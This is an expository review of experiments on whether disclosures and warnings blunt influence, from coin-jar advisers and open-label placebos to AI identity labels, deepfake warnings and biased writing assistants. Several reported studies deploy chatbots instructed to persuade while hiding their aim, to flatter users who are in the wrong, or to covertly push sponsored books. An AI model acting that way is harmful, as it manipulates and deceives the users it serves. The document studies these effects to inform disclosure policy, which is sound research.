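The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some were estimators, who saw each of six jars of money for about ten seconds from about three feet away and earned more the closer their guesses were to its value. The rest were advisers, who examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote a suggested value for an estimator to read. One group of advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Two other groups earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Only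 the estimators advised by one of these two groups saw a note about this incentive, in large bold type directly under the suggestion.

| Average over six jars (true average $18.16) | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
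| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration, and their suggestions rose by $4. Estimators discounted the advice by only $2.47 more, as the gap between suggestion and estimate grew from $5.17 to $7.64, and that change was not statistically significant. The estimators' errors grew, and they earned about a fifth less, a difference that just missed significance.

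The estimators' average after disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right only because students tended to undervalue the coins, and the inflated advice offset part of that error on average. Individual estimates were further from the truth. Because of the same tendency to undervalue, estimators who sensibly discounted the advice could also end up further off.

Cain and his co-authors therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Participants knew more about houses than about jars of coins, and each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds. Advisers had to write the disclosure by hand. They suggested prices $31,351 above their own private estimates when the conflict was undisclosed and $51,562 above them when it was disclosed. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly more after disclosure, by $25,609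 instead of $11,216, but the extra $14,000 or so was less than the rise of about $19,000 in the suggested prices. Estimators' earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.87 a house. Learning the true price of the previous house in the later rounds did not detectably help them.

Cain and his co-authors offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may exaggerate strategically, to make up for how much they expect their advice to be discounted. They may also feel morally entitled to exaggerate, because the other person has had fair warning. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, report later experiments on both mechanisms.

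People also struggle to discount a suggestion even when nobody changes it in response to the warning. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as the US population, then 281 million, after seeing a suggested answer 50% too high or 50% too low. Some read that the suggestion came from a person who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Others read that it was random, or that its source might have had some motive. The suggestions pulled answers strongly towards them, and none of the warnings made a significant difference. By contrast, disclosing the chatbot's intent roughly halved persuasion. A number may be harder to set aside than an argument, because a reader can look for the flaw in an argument.

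Other laboratory studies have found that disclosure helps. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge experiments in which feedback, sanctions or professional norms reduced the harm, but argue that disclosure works best when an experiment makes the adviser's deliberate lying unrealistically obvious. Real advisers are often biased without knowing it, so their clients have no deliberate lie to detect.

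The coin-jar experiment also lacked realism, because its advisers were anonymous and had no reputation to lose. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave advisers in a similar task a reputation to protect. They still concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and that competition for clients may make it unnecessary. The evidence supports only the claim that disclosure can backfire when the adviser is free to respond to it and the recipient has no independent way to judge the advice.

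### Placebos that patients know are placebos

An open-label placebo is a treatment that patients know is inert. If placebos helped only because patients mistook them for drugs, telling patients the truth would remove the benefit. In *Placebos without Deception* (2010), Kaptchuk and colleagues randomly assigned 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome to three weeks of either pills they were told were inert or no pills, with similar attention from staff. At the end, 59% of those who took the pills reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of the others.

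*Open-label placebo vs double-blind placebo for irritable bowel syndrome* (Lembo and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger trial, with 262 people over six weeks. On a 500-point scale of symptom severity, people who knew their pills were placebos improved by 90.6 points, and a group without pills improved by 52.3. A third group took placebos without knowing whether their pills contained peppermint oil, and improved by 100.3 points. The difference between the two placebo groups was not significant. This does not establish that the two were equivalent, but people clearly still improved when they knew they were taking a placebo.

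Patients in these trials reported their own symptoms, and the size of the placebo effect depends heavily on the type of outcome. *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel et al., 2025) pooled 60 trials and found an overall effect of 0.35 standard deviations. The effect was 0.39 for self-reported outcomes and 0.09 for objective ones.

Researchers cannot blind participants in such a trial, because people given an open-label placebo must know what they are taking. Participants who get no pill also know they are missing the treatment under study. Disappointment could lower their ratings, and gratitude or hope could raise the ratings of those who take the pills. The gap between 0.39 and 0.09 could therefore mean that open placebos change how people feel without changing their bodies, or that they partly change how people fill in questionnaires. These explanations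 are especially hard to tell apart for irritable bowel syndrome, because patients experience the illness as pain and discomfort.

Patients in these trials were also told much more than that the pill was inert. Kaptchuk's team said that placebos had produced significant improvement in earlier studies through self-healing processes of mind and body, that the body might respond automatically, and that it was important to take the pills faithfully. The trials therefore show that a benefit can survive disclosure when patients are given another reason to expect relief. They do not show what happens when a doctor says only that the pill is inert.

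### AI assistance that did not exist

Expectations about AI can also be hard to lower. Kloft and colleagues (2024), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, asked people to tell letters apart. They told participants that an AI system would adapt the display and that this would either improve or worsen their performance, but no AI was actually used. Participants expected to do well with the system whichever description they had read, and they performed slightly better when they believed it was running. According to a statistical model of their responses, they did better because they gathered more information before answering. In a replication reported in the same paper, the negative description again failed to lower expectations.

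The evidence on expectations is stronger than the evidence on performance, where the difference was small. Unlike participants in the placebo trials, participants in this experiment were not told beforehand that the AI was a sham, and both descriptions of it were false. The experiment shows that a discouraging description may not reduce people's confidence in AI. To test whether the benefit persists when people know the truth, researchers would have to tell half the participants that no AI was running.

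### What should carry over to AI

The safe-use results are the most promising for AI. A user who follows the instruction "Check any dose against the leaflet" still gets most of the benefit of a chatbot, just as a user who wears gloves can still use drain cleaner. The time needed to check is likely to limit even a good instruction, because checking a dose takes a minute and checking a legal argument may take a day.

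The cigarette results apply less well to AI. Every cigarette does harm, so any fall in smoking counts as success. But an upsetting picture beside every AI answer, like any general warning, could lead users to reject right answers along with wrong ones.

People should get used to AI warnings in almost the same way as they do to other warnings. A notice under every answer is a false alarm whenever the answer is right, so users would learn to ignore it faster if the system were more accurate. Approval prompts for AI agents are repeated in much the same way. Changing the appearance of phone permission warnings slowed habituation, and might do the same for AI notices and prompts.

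Manufacturers could respond to the labels by changing their recipes. A developer can't respond this way to a label that says a chatbot is an AI, because the chatbot will be an AI whatever the developer changes. If the label gave the chatbot's error rate, the developer could work to lower it, which could protect even users who never read the label. However, the developer might improve only the published figure and not the chatbot's accuracy in ordinary use.

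The findings of the conflict-of-interest experiments apply only partly to chatbots. People are likely to have trouble discounting a suggestion whether a person or a chatbot makes it. Moral licensing is a theory about human guilt, so it is more likely to affect the staff who configure a sales chatbot than the chatbot itself. Strategic exaggeration doesn't require guilt, so it could still occur. If a company must disclose its chatbot's sales target, customers become warier, and the company keeps whichever version of the chatbot sells most, it may end up with one that pushes harder, even if nobody at the company intended to offset the disclosure. An experiment that gives the chatbot the same instructions with and without a label cannot detect this change.

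The placebo trials suggest that a chatbot could still comfort people who know it is a machine, particularly if they have also heard that such conversations help. The trials give much less reason to expect gains on objective measures. People may not need protection from the comfort itself, since a patient who feels better after an inert pill has lost little, provided that the pill did not replace a treatment that works.

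## Experiments that label an AI speaker or state its aim

Researchers isolate the effect of a label by giving everyone the same AI-written message or chatbot and varying only how they describe it. In most of these experiments, telling people that the source is an AI makes little difference to how much it persuades them, though it does change some of their other responses to AI. People have resisted a chatbot much more, however, after learning its aim.

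### Identity labels and persuasion

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message in favour of a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an "expert AI model" had generated the message, some were told that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest saw no author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% interval from −1.73 to 1.96), and messages with the AI label raised support by 1.04 points less than those with the human label. Neither difference was statistically significant. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

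Many of these readers learned something from the label, unlike the users of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot. Without a label, 31% thought an AI had written the message, 39% thought a human had, and the rest were unsure. Among people who saw a label, 92% believed it. If the AI label could affect only the 69% who would not otherwise have named an AI as the author, the largest average reduction inside the interval, 1.73 points, would be an average of about 2.5 points among them, or a quarter of the message's effect. Prior knowledge therefore does not fully explain why identity labels have so little effect.

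The word "expert" may have offset some distrust of AI. The messages were factual and few people had firm views on the policies, so a label might matter more with an emotional appeal. Older people responded about 3 points less to the AI label than to the human one, but Gallegos and colleagues found no comparable effect for the other four characteristics they tested.

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested conversations instead of messages. Its 955 participants each described a conspiracy theory or other poorly supported claim that they believed, then discussed it for two rounds with a chatbot that argued against it. Some read that their partner was an AI, and others read that it was an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other claims, and the fall did not differ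 significantly between the two groups.

However, only 45% of the "expert" group later wrote about their partner in clearly human terms, and 21% suspected an AI. The two groups' beliefs may therefore have differed less than the researchers intended, which would make any effect of identity harder to see. Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 to 1 in favour of no effect. A Bayes factor measures how much better one statistical model predicts the data than another. Here, the model that predicted worse included the chatbot's tone and several interactions as well as the description of the speaker, so the figure does not apply to the label alone.

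*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment with a similar method, found the opposite. Its participants disliked the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when they thought they were talking to an AI and by 13 points when they thought they were talking to a journalist, a student or a trainee social worker. The researchers had predicted a larger drop with the AI label because people might feel less judged by a machine, but participants rated the supposed human as more neutral.

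Part of this gap may come from whom the researchers excluded. They dropped 87 people, roughly a third of the human-label group, for doubting that their partner was human. They did not exclude suspicious people from the AI group, and suspicious people may be harder to persuade. If the 87 had shifted by 7 points, like the AI group, including them would shrink the gap from 5.9 points to about 4. If they had not shifted at all, the gap would shrink to less than 2. Ballot and colleagues acknowledge that they may have kept the most gullible participants. They also suggest that people have become warier of chatbots and care more about the source when the subject is their health.

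Both conversation experiments compare an AI with a supposed human. A labelling law usually adds a label to messages that would otherwise have none, so comparing labelled with unlabelled messages is more useful for judging such a law. The result for COVID-19 theories is more relevant to whether operators should be allowed to pass a chatbot off as a person, since that deception may nearly double the chatbot's influence.

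Older research also suggests that the source matters little on average. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human sources did not differ in their effects on perceptions, attitudes or behaviour, although AI sources changed people's intentions less.

### Responses that depend on who is speaking

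An identity label has more effect when the origin of something is part of the evidence for it. A reader can judge an argument about college sports without knowing who wrote it. But a photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood because someone stood there with a camera, and an AI-generated picture of the same street is not. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and willingness to share the posts by 0.15 and 0.11.

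Comfort also depends partly on who seems to be offering it. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) in which people received supportive replies from an AI or a human, with labels that were sometimes false. The AI's replies generally made people feel more heard, but they lost this advantage when recipients believed that an AI had written them. When the labels were accurate, AI and human replies made people feel equally heard.

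*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found this effect again when every reply came from an AI and only the label varied. It also found that people who can choose often prefer a human, even though they rate the AI's empathy higher. Most labelling experiments don't measure these choices because they assign people to a speaker. A label might stop someone from starting a conversation even if it would not weaken the conversation's effect.

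In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated the same medical advice as less empathic (d = 0.27) and less reliable (d = 0.28) when the label named an AI as its author instead of a human. Adding a human co-author to the label did not raise these ratings. People found the advice equally easy to understand whichever label it carried.

Distrust of this kind can make people learn less from good information. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 Americans posts from the Instagram account of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, on subjects such as strep throat and antibiotics. People who saw a label from the start saying that AI had been involved found the posts less credible and retained 17% less of the information. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had used AI to make the posts, so the labels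 were false. The experiment therefore measures the effect of believing that AI was involved.

People who learned about the use of AI only after reading all the posts trusted the CDC less than people who had known from the start. In *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (Long, 2025), an AI byline at the top of a news story made no significant difference to its credibility, but revealing the AI's role afterwards reduced trust in both the story and its source. Early disclosure may therefore protect the publisher's reputation even when it doesn't help the reader.

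The most troubling result for identity labels comes from Lin and Zhang's *Visible sources and invisible risks*, an experiment in China. In it, 433 people rated the credibility of eight AI-written posts about food safety and health, half true and half false. Some posts, chosen at random, had a red notice at the top identifying them as AI-generated. The notice lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of false ones.

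Lin and Zhang suggest that readers think of AI as objective, which makes false claims that look factual more believable, but also as cold and poor at explaining, which makes true claims less believable. A simpler possibility is that the label merely made people less sure of their own judgement. The researchers had selected true posts that scored above 3.5 in a pretest and false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5, so this uncertainty would move both sets of ratings towards the middle of the scale and produce the same pattern. On either explanation, readers saw less difference between true and false posts when the label was present.

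The finding needs to be replicated with more than four true and four false posts. Participants also saw labeled and unlabeled posts in one sitting, which draws attention to the label. Gallegos and colleagues, who showed each person a single message, found no effect on perceived accuracy. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) also found that labels lower perceived accuracy but have limited effects beyond that, in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*.

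### Disclosing what the chatbot was told to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested both a plain AI label and a disclosure that also stated the chatbot's purpose. Each of their 1,500 British participants talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. They instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence and to keep its goal secret. It had no information about which disclosure a user had seen, so it could not adapt its arguments accordingly.

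The intent disclosure used the same card as the AI label, with a highlighted box added. The box stated that the chatbot had been instructed to change the reader's opinion, named the position it would defend, and disclosed that it had been told not to reveal this. Below the box, the card quoted part of the instructions word for word and listed the methods the chatbot would use, such as data and expert opinions. People had to keep the card open for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the main point throughout the chat.

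| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the policy (points out of 100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Knew they had talked to an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Openly disagreed during the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The intent disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with no disclosure (95% interval 4.4 to 9.2). That interval runs from about a third to nearly three-quarters of the chatbot's usual effect. The estimated effect was a reduction on all 60 policies. Any effect of the plain label was well within the 3.7-point bounds, and that label barely changed people's warmth towards the chatbot or their sense of being manipulated.

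People who knew the chatbot's intent looked for flaws in its arguments more often and found it colder and more manipulative. They also favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind it, but they were not significantly angrier. Some may have understated how much their opinions changed because they did not want to look easily led. That probably does not fully explain the smaller change they reported, because twice as many of them openly disagreed with the chatbot during the conversation, before anyone asked for their final opinion.

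Only 79% of this group later remembered the intent disclosure, compared with 98% who remembered the plain label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore also estimated the effect on people who took it in, which was 8.57 points. They divided the difference between the two labeled groups, 6.66 points in this analysis, by 0.777, the difference in the share of people who reported seeing an intent disclosure. This assumes that the disclosure had no effect on people who forgot it. If it prompted some of them to argue back during the chat, the estimate is too high.

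The disclosure had several parts, shown together, so the experiment cannot show which part worked. Disclosing the order to hide the goal may have been especially damaging, and a campaign that gave no such order would have a milder disclosure. People also saw the disclosure in only one conversation, and they might start to ignore it if they saw it repeatedly, as people do with security warnings.

An intent disclosure also depends on the honesty of whoever runs the chatbot. A campaign could describe its aim as "informing residents about the policy" and not mention that it instructed the chatbot to persuade them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that these disclosures should be binding and open to audit. An identity label is easier to enforce because an inspector only has to establish that the speaker is an AI.

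The disclosure halved persuasion, but that did not necessarily protect people. An automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's checkable claims as accurate, so people who resisted it were mostly resisting true statements. Some skepticism was still reasonable, because the chatbot had been assigned to argue one side, and true facts can mislead when they are selected to support a position. But the experiment did not include a chatbot that argued from false claims, so it cannot show whether the disclosure helped people tell true claims from false ones or only made them harder to persuade.

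### Warning people about flattery

Ibrahim and colleagues tested banners on a chatbot that always took the user's side in a personal conflict. One banner stated only that the chatbot was AI. Another added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The most severe also mentioned harm to people's relationships and well-being. A comparison group saw no banner.

The two warnings about flattery reduced trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and each reduced its perceived objectivity by 0.11. They also made people less likely to say they would use it again. The plain AI banner had no significant effect on any of these ratings.

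The researchers decided in advance how to judge whether the banners reduced the chatbot's influence on users. They would accept that a banner had no meaningful benefit if the 95% interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more. They would conclude that it helped if the whole interval was above zero. In the table, positive numbers are improvements, meaning that people felt less sure they were in the right or more willing to repair the conflict.

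| Banner | Felt less in the right | More willing to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.15): borderline | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14): no meaningful benefit |
| May flatter you | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.19): inconclusive | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17): inconclusive |
| May flatter you, with harm | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20): inconclusive | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09): no meaningful benefit |

Only two of the six results support the claim that a banner had no meaningful benefit. A third result falls on the boundary once rounded. The other three are inconclusive, including both results for the plain flattery warning. The claim in the paper's title, that warning labels do not shift the AI's influence, is therefore stronger than the results support.

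The results for the plain flattery warning are also weak evidence that a warning can change what people think of the chatbot without changing how it affects them. The warning reduced perceived objectivity by 0.11, which was significant, and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08, which was not. These estimates are too close together to show that the warning worked on one and failed on the other. The severe warning provides better evidence, because it clearly lowered trust but made almost no difference to people's willingness to repair the conflict.

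Every participant also talked to a flattering chatbot. Earlier studies found that flattery makes people less willing to repair conflicts, but this one had no ordinary chatbot for comparison, so it could not measure how much influence the warnings had to remove. This complicates the comparison with the policy experiment, in which the chatbot's full effect was about 0.47 standard deviations and the intent disclosure removed 0.25. None of the six intervals in the table includes an improvement as large as 0.25. But if flattery had shifted people by only 0.3, a warning that removed half its influence would have produced an improvement of 0.15, and three of the four intervals for the flattery warnings include that value.

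### Why stating the aim worked better

The disclosures differed partly in whether people could tell how to correct for the problem. The intent card named the position the chatbot would push, so readers could adjust their view in the opposite direction without knowing anything about the policy. The flattery banner warned people about the chatbot agreeing with them when they were wrong. Someone who feels in the right will assume that this time the agreement is deserved. To use the warning, they would first have to work out whether they were right, which is the question they had brought to the chatbot.

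An American experiment suggests that people do respond to an AI system's bias when they know which side it favours. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 people who held views that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person discussed one such view with ChatGPT, which tried to change their mind. Some first read a general warning that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. Others read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. A stronger version of this message also described the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and included a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

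The stronger message reduced the chatbot's effect by 28% (95% interval from 16% to 40%) compared with no message, and the lighter one by 23%. People who read either message also changed their minds significantly less than those who read the general warning. Those who read the stronger message wrote more to the chatbot and argued with it more. Like the flattery banner, these messages described a fault in the system rather than an instruction from its operator, so disclosing something other than the aim can also reduce a chatbot's effect.

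| What people learned about the chatbot | Study | Effect on its influence |
|---|---|---|
| It is an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Practically none |
| It may agree with you when you are wrong | Ibrahim and colleagues | Unclear, but probably less than 0.2 standard deviations |
| Its training data favours the party you oppose | DiGiuseppe and Robison | Down by about a quarter |
| It has instructions to make you support this policy | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Down by about half |

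The percentages come from different chatbots, subjects and scales, so the order of the last two rows could easily change in a direct comparison. The party messages also show that a disclosure can leave users worse off by making a chatbot less persuasive. ChatGPT was arguing for the economists' consensus, and every fact about Altman was true. Among people who strongly held the mistaken view, 22.1% of those who read the stronger message beforehand gave it up completely, compared with 34.4% of those who read nothing. If the economists were right, accurate information about the chatbot left these people with less accurate beliefs about the economy.

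Knowing the direction of the bias does not fully explain the results, because users could also infer from the flattery banner that the chatbot would be too kind to them. But the banner did not point to an opponent. The intent card revealed a campaign that wanted something from the reader, and the party messages linked ChatGPT to a rival political side, whereas a chatbot that takes the user's side in a quarrel seems to be an ally. People may also be more willing to give up a new opinion about tax than to think less of themselves.

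Ibrahim and colleagues had instructed their chatbot to flatter users by treating their actions as reasonable and justified, but their banners told users only that it "may" do this. A banner such as "This chatbot has been instructed to take your side" would have disclosed the aim behind the same behaviour. If that banner reduced the chatbot's influence and the vaguer one did not, the wording of the original warning would be to blame. If both failed, the more likely explanation would be that people find it hard to discount praise even when they know someone ordered it.

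## Experiments that warn people before exposure or tell them afterwards

The labels on policy messages and chatbots did not tell people whether the message was true. Other researchers have given people stronger reasons for distrust, telling them that a video is fake, that a writing tool favours one side, or that a recommendation is paid for. A few also recorded who believed this information, so their results can show whether people are still influenced by what they saw when they know the truth about it.

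### Confessions that viewers know are fake

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made video of someone doing or saying something they never did. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched what looked like secret footage of a local official, John Carter, admitting that he had taken a bribe. In the third, they watched a vegan influencer confess to eating meat. The researchers invented both people and made the deepfakes themselves, so nobody could have seen the videos before.

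Some participants first read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". In the first two experiments, a control group watched a version of the bribery video in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession. Everyone then rated the person's guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to 3 ("definitely yes"), with "impossible to say" in the middle, and explained their answer. The table shows the share who leaned towards guilty and gave the video as a reason.

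| Experiment | Control video | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, specific warning | Warned and thought it was fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bribe) | 12.0% | not tested | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| 2 (bribe) | 10.4% | 86.5% | 47.1% | 44.7% |
| 3 (eating meat) | not tested | 87.5% | 56.0% | 50.0% |

(In the second experiment, the last column includes people who read only a general warning that deepfakes exist.)

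In the second experiment, the specific warning reduced the deepfake's effect on guilt ratings by about 63%, from 2.43 points to 0.91. The average rating was −0.29 in the control group, 2.14 after the deepfake alone and 0.62 after the deepfake with the warning. Warned viewers should have answered like the control group if they gave the fake no weight, but their average rating was still higher.

Disbelief in the warning does not explain the video's remaining influence. In the first experiment, the 52 people who thought the video was fake gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, the same as the average for all 75 people who read the warning. But those 52 include people who answered only "maybe yes" when asked whether the video was a deepfake. Someone that unsure has some reason to think the man may be guilty, and the table counts an answer of maybe guilty as a guilty verdict.

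Carter exists only in the experiment, so participants were judging a fictional man by a video that was fake within the fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky point out that some may have answered about the story, much as a filmgoer calls a character a murderer while knowing that the actor killed nobody. The participants' written explanations showed no sign of this confusion, but the researchers say they cannot rule it out. The third experiment also had no control group, so its only neutral baseline was the middle of the scale.

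In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on a larger scale, with two experiments of 1,250 British residents each. Participants read about a hit-and-run crash. Most of them then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. A warning that the content was "likely to be false" lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but the ratings were still higher than among people who saw no video.

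In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Even when viewers heard about the fraud convictions and were also warned, the video had about half the effect it had on viewers who heard the witness was a doctor and got no warning. The samples were large enough that chance is unlikely to explain this result. But the case was fictional, and the word "likely" in the warning left viewers some room to believe the accusation.

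### The continued influence effect

Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024) explain in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* that misinformation often keeps affecting people's reasoning after someone has corrected it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. One theory is that people build a mental model of an event and dislike gaps in it. In the hit-and-run case, rejecting the accusation would leave their model of the crash without a driver, so they keep using the accusation even though they doubt it.

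If this theory is right, naming a different driver should work better than giving a stronger warning, but neither experiment tested that. The theory also fits the confession videos less well. Nobody had separately reported a bribe or an eaten burger, so a viewer who dismissed the videos would have had no event left to explain.

Correcting a particular claim seems to work better than discrediting its source. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025), people read a one-sided AI-written article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. Some first read a passage explaining why AI-generated text can be biased or false. The passage lowered their trust in AI-generated information in general, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence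 on their reasoning. Correcting the article's content afterwards did reduce its influence, but only the passage and the correction together eliminated it.

The two messages differed in both timing and content, so this result does not show that telling people afterwards is better. It does suggest why a deepfake still has some influence on viewers who were warned about it. The warning discredits the video but gives viewers no evidence about whether the official took a bribe.

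### Damage to real politicians

Studies using deepfakes of real politicians avoid the problem of fictional characters. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in *Communication Research* by Michael Hameleers and colleagues, who surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands over a week in 2021. Some watched a genuine political speech. Others watched a deepfake in which the American politician Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the Capitol rioters, or one in which the Dutch Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma seemed to give an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

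Viewers found the deepfakes much less believable than the real speeches, but the deepfakes still lowered their opinion of the politicians. Fact-checks shown afterwards made people even less likely to believe the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations. A media literacy warning shown beforehand had almost no effect. The deepfakes did not make viewers more sympathetic to the riot.

This resembles the split between stated beliefs and automatic reactions that Gendler and others describe. But Petrova reports averages for whole groups, so part of the damage could have come from viewers who believed the videos were real. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week, which makes the finding less worrying in general, though not for a video released two days before an election. The 2021 fakes had visual glitches and used voice actors, and more convincing ones might do more harm.

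### A writing assistant that takes sides

Autocomplete differs from a video or a chatbot because users write the argument themselves. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. An assistant that favoured one side changed both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two further experiments on 2,582 people and tested whether warnings help.

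In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. As some of them typed, an AI assistant suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to testing than those of people who wrote unaided. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions.

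Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing. The list had less influence than the autocomplete, so the arguments alone cannot account for the whole effect.

In the second experiment, 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had measured participants' opinions weeks earlier, and told some of them about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither message detectably reduced the shift in participants' opinions. A small reduction remains possible, but Williams-Ceci and colleagues had expected a clear one because similar warnings had worked against misinformation.

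The warnings may have failed because they only gave people a reason to discount the biased assistant's suggestions. By the time people answer a survey, many of the arguments they remember are ones they put into their own words, and they may see no reason to discount those. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people might adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find one side's points easier to recall.

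The last of these explanations, easier recall, best fits *Reactive Writers* (2026), which found that people who write with AI stop retrieving ideas from memory and instead evaluate and develop the ideas on the screen. Easier recall could also explain why people who rejected every suggestion still shifted, since they had read the suggestions to reject them. If this is the cause, people who list their own reasons before they turn on the assistant should shift less, with or without a warning.

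Warning writers about how AI changes the impression they give also had little effect. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* that AI help made writers' political opinions seem more extreme to readers, which most writers said they did not want. In a follow-up with 669 writers, some had to acknowledge a pop-up about such distortions before they edited an AI-written paragraph, and again before they chose between it and their own. Writers who saw no pop-up edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred 57.8% of them to their own. None of the pop-ups reliably changed either figure.

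Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why writers prefer the AI text. But the pop-ups described only a general tendency. A writer who reread the paragraph and agreed with every sentence could not tell how extreme it would seem to a stranger.

### Sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured a choice instead of an opinion. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book to receive after the experiment, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books participants saw to be "sponsored".

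| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Score for identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants read a warning beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products. With this warning and the labels, the share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower. The difference was not statistically significant, but that does not mean it was zero. The two percentages have standard errors of 2.4 and 2.5, so the standard error of the difference is √(2.4² + 2.5²), or about 3.5. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 1 point.

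Instructing the chatbot to persuade added 34.4 points compared with the neutral chatbot, so the disclosure may have removed anywhere from none to more than a third of the chatbot's persuasive effect. The upper end of that range overlaps with the interval for the intent disclosure on policy chatbots, which began at about a third. Salvi and colleagues chose group sizes to detect a difference of about 10 points. They also tested the labelled and unlabelled versions in separate studies about two weeks apart, so differences between the two groups of participants may have affected the comparison.

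The promotion clearly kept most of its influence despite the disclosure, whatever the exact reduction. The sponsored books were selected at random, so they were as good as the others on average, and choosing one was not in itself a mistake. But someone who ignored the promotion would have chosen one about 20% of the time. Even if the disclosure lowered the share of participants who chose one by 12.5 points, nearly half would still have done so.

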